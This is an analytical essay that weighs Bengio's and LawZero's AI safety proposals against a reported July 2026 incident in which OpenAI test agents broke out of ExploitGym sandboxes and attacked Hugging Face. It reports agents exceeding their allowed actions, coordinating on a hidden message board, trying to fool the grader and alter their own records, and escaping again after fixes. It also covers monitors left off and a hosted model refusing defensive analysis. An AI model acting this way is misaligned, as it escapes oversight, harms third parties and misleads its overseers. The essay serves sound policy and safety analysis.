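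The question is awkward for LawZero because it relies on open models. Its experiment used models whose internal activity researchers can inspect and change, and Bengio told The Guardian that open models would be the starting point for training its own systems. Yet publishing the weights of a powerful Predictor would give everyone the main component of the unguarded planner described above. Under Bengio's rule, a regulator would have to decide whether LawZero could publish them.

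Complete secrecy would make LawZero's central claim impossible to check. Two Predictors might give identical answers in every test even if one developer had followed the training rules and the other had kept whichever version its customers preferred. To tell them apart, an outside auditor would need the training code, samples of the contextualised data, and records of which versions the developer had rejected and why. LawZero could give auditors access to these on secure computers without publishing the weights. It could also publish its methods and negative results from small-scale work, where the risk of misuse is low.

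## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a test of the proposals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of people losing control of an AI system. The attack is a useful test of Bengio's proposals because two detailed reports from that August describe what the agents did, and one also describes what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

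### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. During the attack, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

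OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

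Most of the agents had already found the hidden code by a shortcut. After reading a paper about the test, they wrote that a grader would also check how they had obtained the code. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Booth calls the immediate consequences limited, but notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

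OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 5 July: OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service that supplied their software. It took the service offline and fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders in charge did not understand the importance of the message board.
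- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, agents had built another message board.
- 11–13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.
- 19 July: OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. It traced the attack to its agents the next day.

OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

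### Two readings of the same facts

Bengio sees the attack as an example of the behaviour he had warned about. In July he wrote that AI agents were willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of misaligned goals, and called this real case a "wake-up call" (The Indian Express, *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). In September he warned of agents that could get past security barriers and "enter any company" (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*).

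Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that calling an agent reckless is a category error. In her view, an AI system's only purposes come from its developer's specifications, incentives and tests, so its deceptive behaviour is evidence about the developer's safety case and testing. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward also denied that the agent had gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked.

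The missed warnings are the best evidence that this was an ordinary security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to serious gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved that version with hindsight, so the one available in July might have done worse.

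Other facts support Bengio's position. The detailed reports, which appeared five weeks after Woodward spoke, show that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then continued. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. When OpenAI repaired its systems, the agents found another way out.

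The agents also tried to fool the grader and alter the records of their own actions. This resembles the reward tampering in Bengio's argument, though the agents were trying to pass one test, not to control their reward permanently. Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small trials, and whenever the agents explained their interest in altering records, their aim was to deceive the automated grader, not people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack.

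OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). That seems right, because better supervision would probably have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have ignored their instructions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

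"Loss of control" describes the incident less accurately if it means that people can no longer stop a system. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it noticed the suspicious activity, and neither report describes an agent that successfully resisted being stopped. The agents were out of control for days mainly because nobody who understood the danger was watching.

The two readings lead to similar policies. Dignum wants compulsory testing before deployment, incident reports, liability for foreseeable harm and enforceable conditions for releasing autonomous systems. Bengio has asked for much the same. They differ more over whether to prioritise technical work on the agents themselves, such as LawZero's.

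### Would limits, proof or a licence have prevented it?

Neither investigation examined Bengio's proposals, so what follows is analysis of what they might have changed.

Limiting what agents may do on the internet would have achieved little by itself, because OpenAI had already tried to keep these agents offline. In 2023, Bengio called for strict requirements or bans on reinforcement learning in highly advanced systems. A ban could have prevented the attack if regulators had chosen one despite the harm to other research, and had applied it to the internal model. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced these attempts.

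The narrower 2024 proposal to forbid long-term planning agents might not have covered the model, because each task ended when the agent submitted its answer. Yet some agents worked for days, long enough to organise hundreds of others. A law based on task length could fail to cover what many agents can do together.

A single proof of safety before training would probably have failed too. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and could have presented it as evidence of containment. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so a regulator might well have accepted that evidence. Bengio's July 2023 version of the proposal would have worked better because it required documentation and independent audits throughout a system's use. An auditor who learned of the message board in May or June could have asked OpenAI to show again that its agents were isolated.

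Evidence about one agent also says little about a test with thousands. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 agents, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

One success is enough if the agent that succeeds can tell the others, so a safety case would have to cover the whole test, including how agents might communicate.

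Bengio's rule that developers must prove safety could also lead to more tests like ExploitGym, which they need to show what a model can do. Simon Blanchette, a lecturer at McGill University, argues that such tests can transfer risk to outsiders who did not agree to take part (McGill University, *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance*, 2026). Regulators would have to set safety conditions for the tests as well as for the models.

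OpenAI would probably have qualified for a frontier licence, since it had more money and safety staff than most applicants would. The operator of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a licence when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. The licence was more useful after the accident, because it let the regulator keep the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985.

With a similar power, an AI regulator could have delayed the restart on 7 July. But a report from the leaders who handled the 5 July incident might not have mentioned the message board, because they did not understand its importance. The regulator would have needed its own inspectors who could question the staff and read the logs. With registration, the government would at least have known that the internal model existed. Bengio and Charlotte Stix made a similar proposal in October 2025, calling for transparency and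 public oversight of AI that companies use internally.

### Weights, liability and insurance

A rule on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, because the weights of the models involved were not public. The attack does show that a company cannot keep its weights secret without good containment. An agent that takes over a company's network might be able to copy its own weights to outside computers, though neither report says this happened.

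Hugging Face's response provided an argument for open models. The company tried to analyse the attack records with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds, so it ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead. Ng (2026) concluded in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make cyber defence easier. Platformer accepts that this is a reason to keep them available to defenders, but warns that a much more capable open model might help attackers more.

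Bengio's rule could allow for both possibilities, since he asked the regulator to weigh the benefits of publication against the dangers. The example would then favour publishing models as capable as GLM 5.2, though less strongly if companies gave trusted defenders access to closed models without the usual restrictions.

Liability already existed in July and did not prevent the attack. Clearer rules might have made OpenAI more careful, but the damages it could have owed were small if the harm was as limited as it appears. OpenAI also had to weigh them against the delay and expense of suspending its tests. The attack is weak evidence for replacing negligence with strict liability, because a court could probably find negligence in the missed warnings and the decision to leave the monitors off. Strict liability would matter more after an attack that a careful company could not have prevented.

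Compulsory insurance could have compensated Hugging Face if the policy covered internal tests. An insurer might also have required monitoring whenever OpenAI switched off other safeguards. It would have been less likely to notice the message board, which appeared in May and was gone by early July, unless its inspectors visited during those weeks. Insurers can now ask developers about a real attack when they set premiums, though one incident is not enough to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

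### A guardrail that nobody switched on

A guardrail that checked each action is the proposal most likely to have stopped the attack. OpenAI's automatic review system flagged many dangerous actions when the company ran it on some of the agents' records. In another experiment, using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In the example of 20,000 agents, reducing each agent's chance of escape by a factor of 100 would lower the probability that at least one escapes from 86% to about 2%.

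These results support guardrails in general, not Scientist AI in particular. OpenAI already had protections for its customers but had not applied them to the test, and a guardrail from LawZero would not have helped either if it had been switched off. OpenAI had a reason to remove some protections, since a filter that blocks all hacking would keep the test from measuring how well a model can hack. But a guardrail could permit attacks on the test software and block attempts to reach anything else.

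The investigation itself still offers some evidence for Bengio's non-agentic guardrail. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was so much of it. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board. A system that only estimates the probability of harm might be harder to persuade, but LawZero has not yet tested one on records like these.

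### What followed in law

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission and to order changes in how OpenAI develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

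LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by disabling safeguards and then failing to supervise its agents carefully. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face is not a party to the case and worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach. A company in that position may see little benefit in suing, which is a weakness of any policy that relies on victims to punish careless developers.

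LASST is using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders and the return of money but not damages. LASST must first show that it suffered an economic loss. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to inform regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can suffer such a loss by spending staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission. OpenAI could reply that informing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

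The suit could also test whether a company can escape responsibility because its agent chose its own actions. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). But the anti-hacking law applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening.

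The Hawley–Murphy bill would weaken that defence, because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack and so had "reason to know" about it. Even if the AI Kill Switch Act covered such tests, a developer would have to notice an escape before using the switch, as Blanchette points out. By late November, Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to contain their agents during tests, though Democrats were preparing bills on testing.

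OpenAI made some changes voluntarily. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. These measures address many of the mistakes made in July, but OpenAI can change them at any time.

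Before the attack, some experts had said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", Fortune reported. After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission that could compel witnesses to testify. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model, and their agreement excluded how its behaviour arose in training. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. A regulator would learn of an incident from the compulsory reports Bengio proposes, but would need the kind of access METR describes to find out why it happened.
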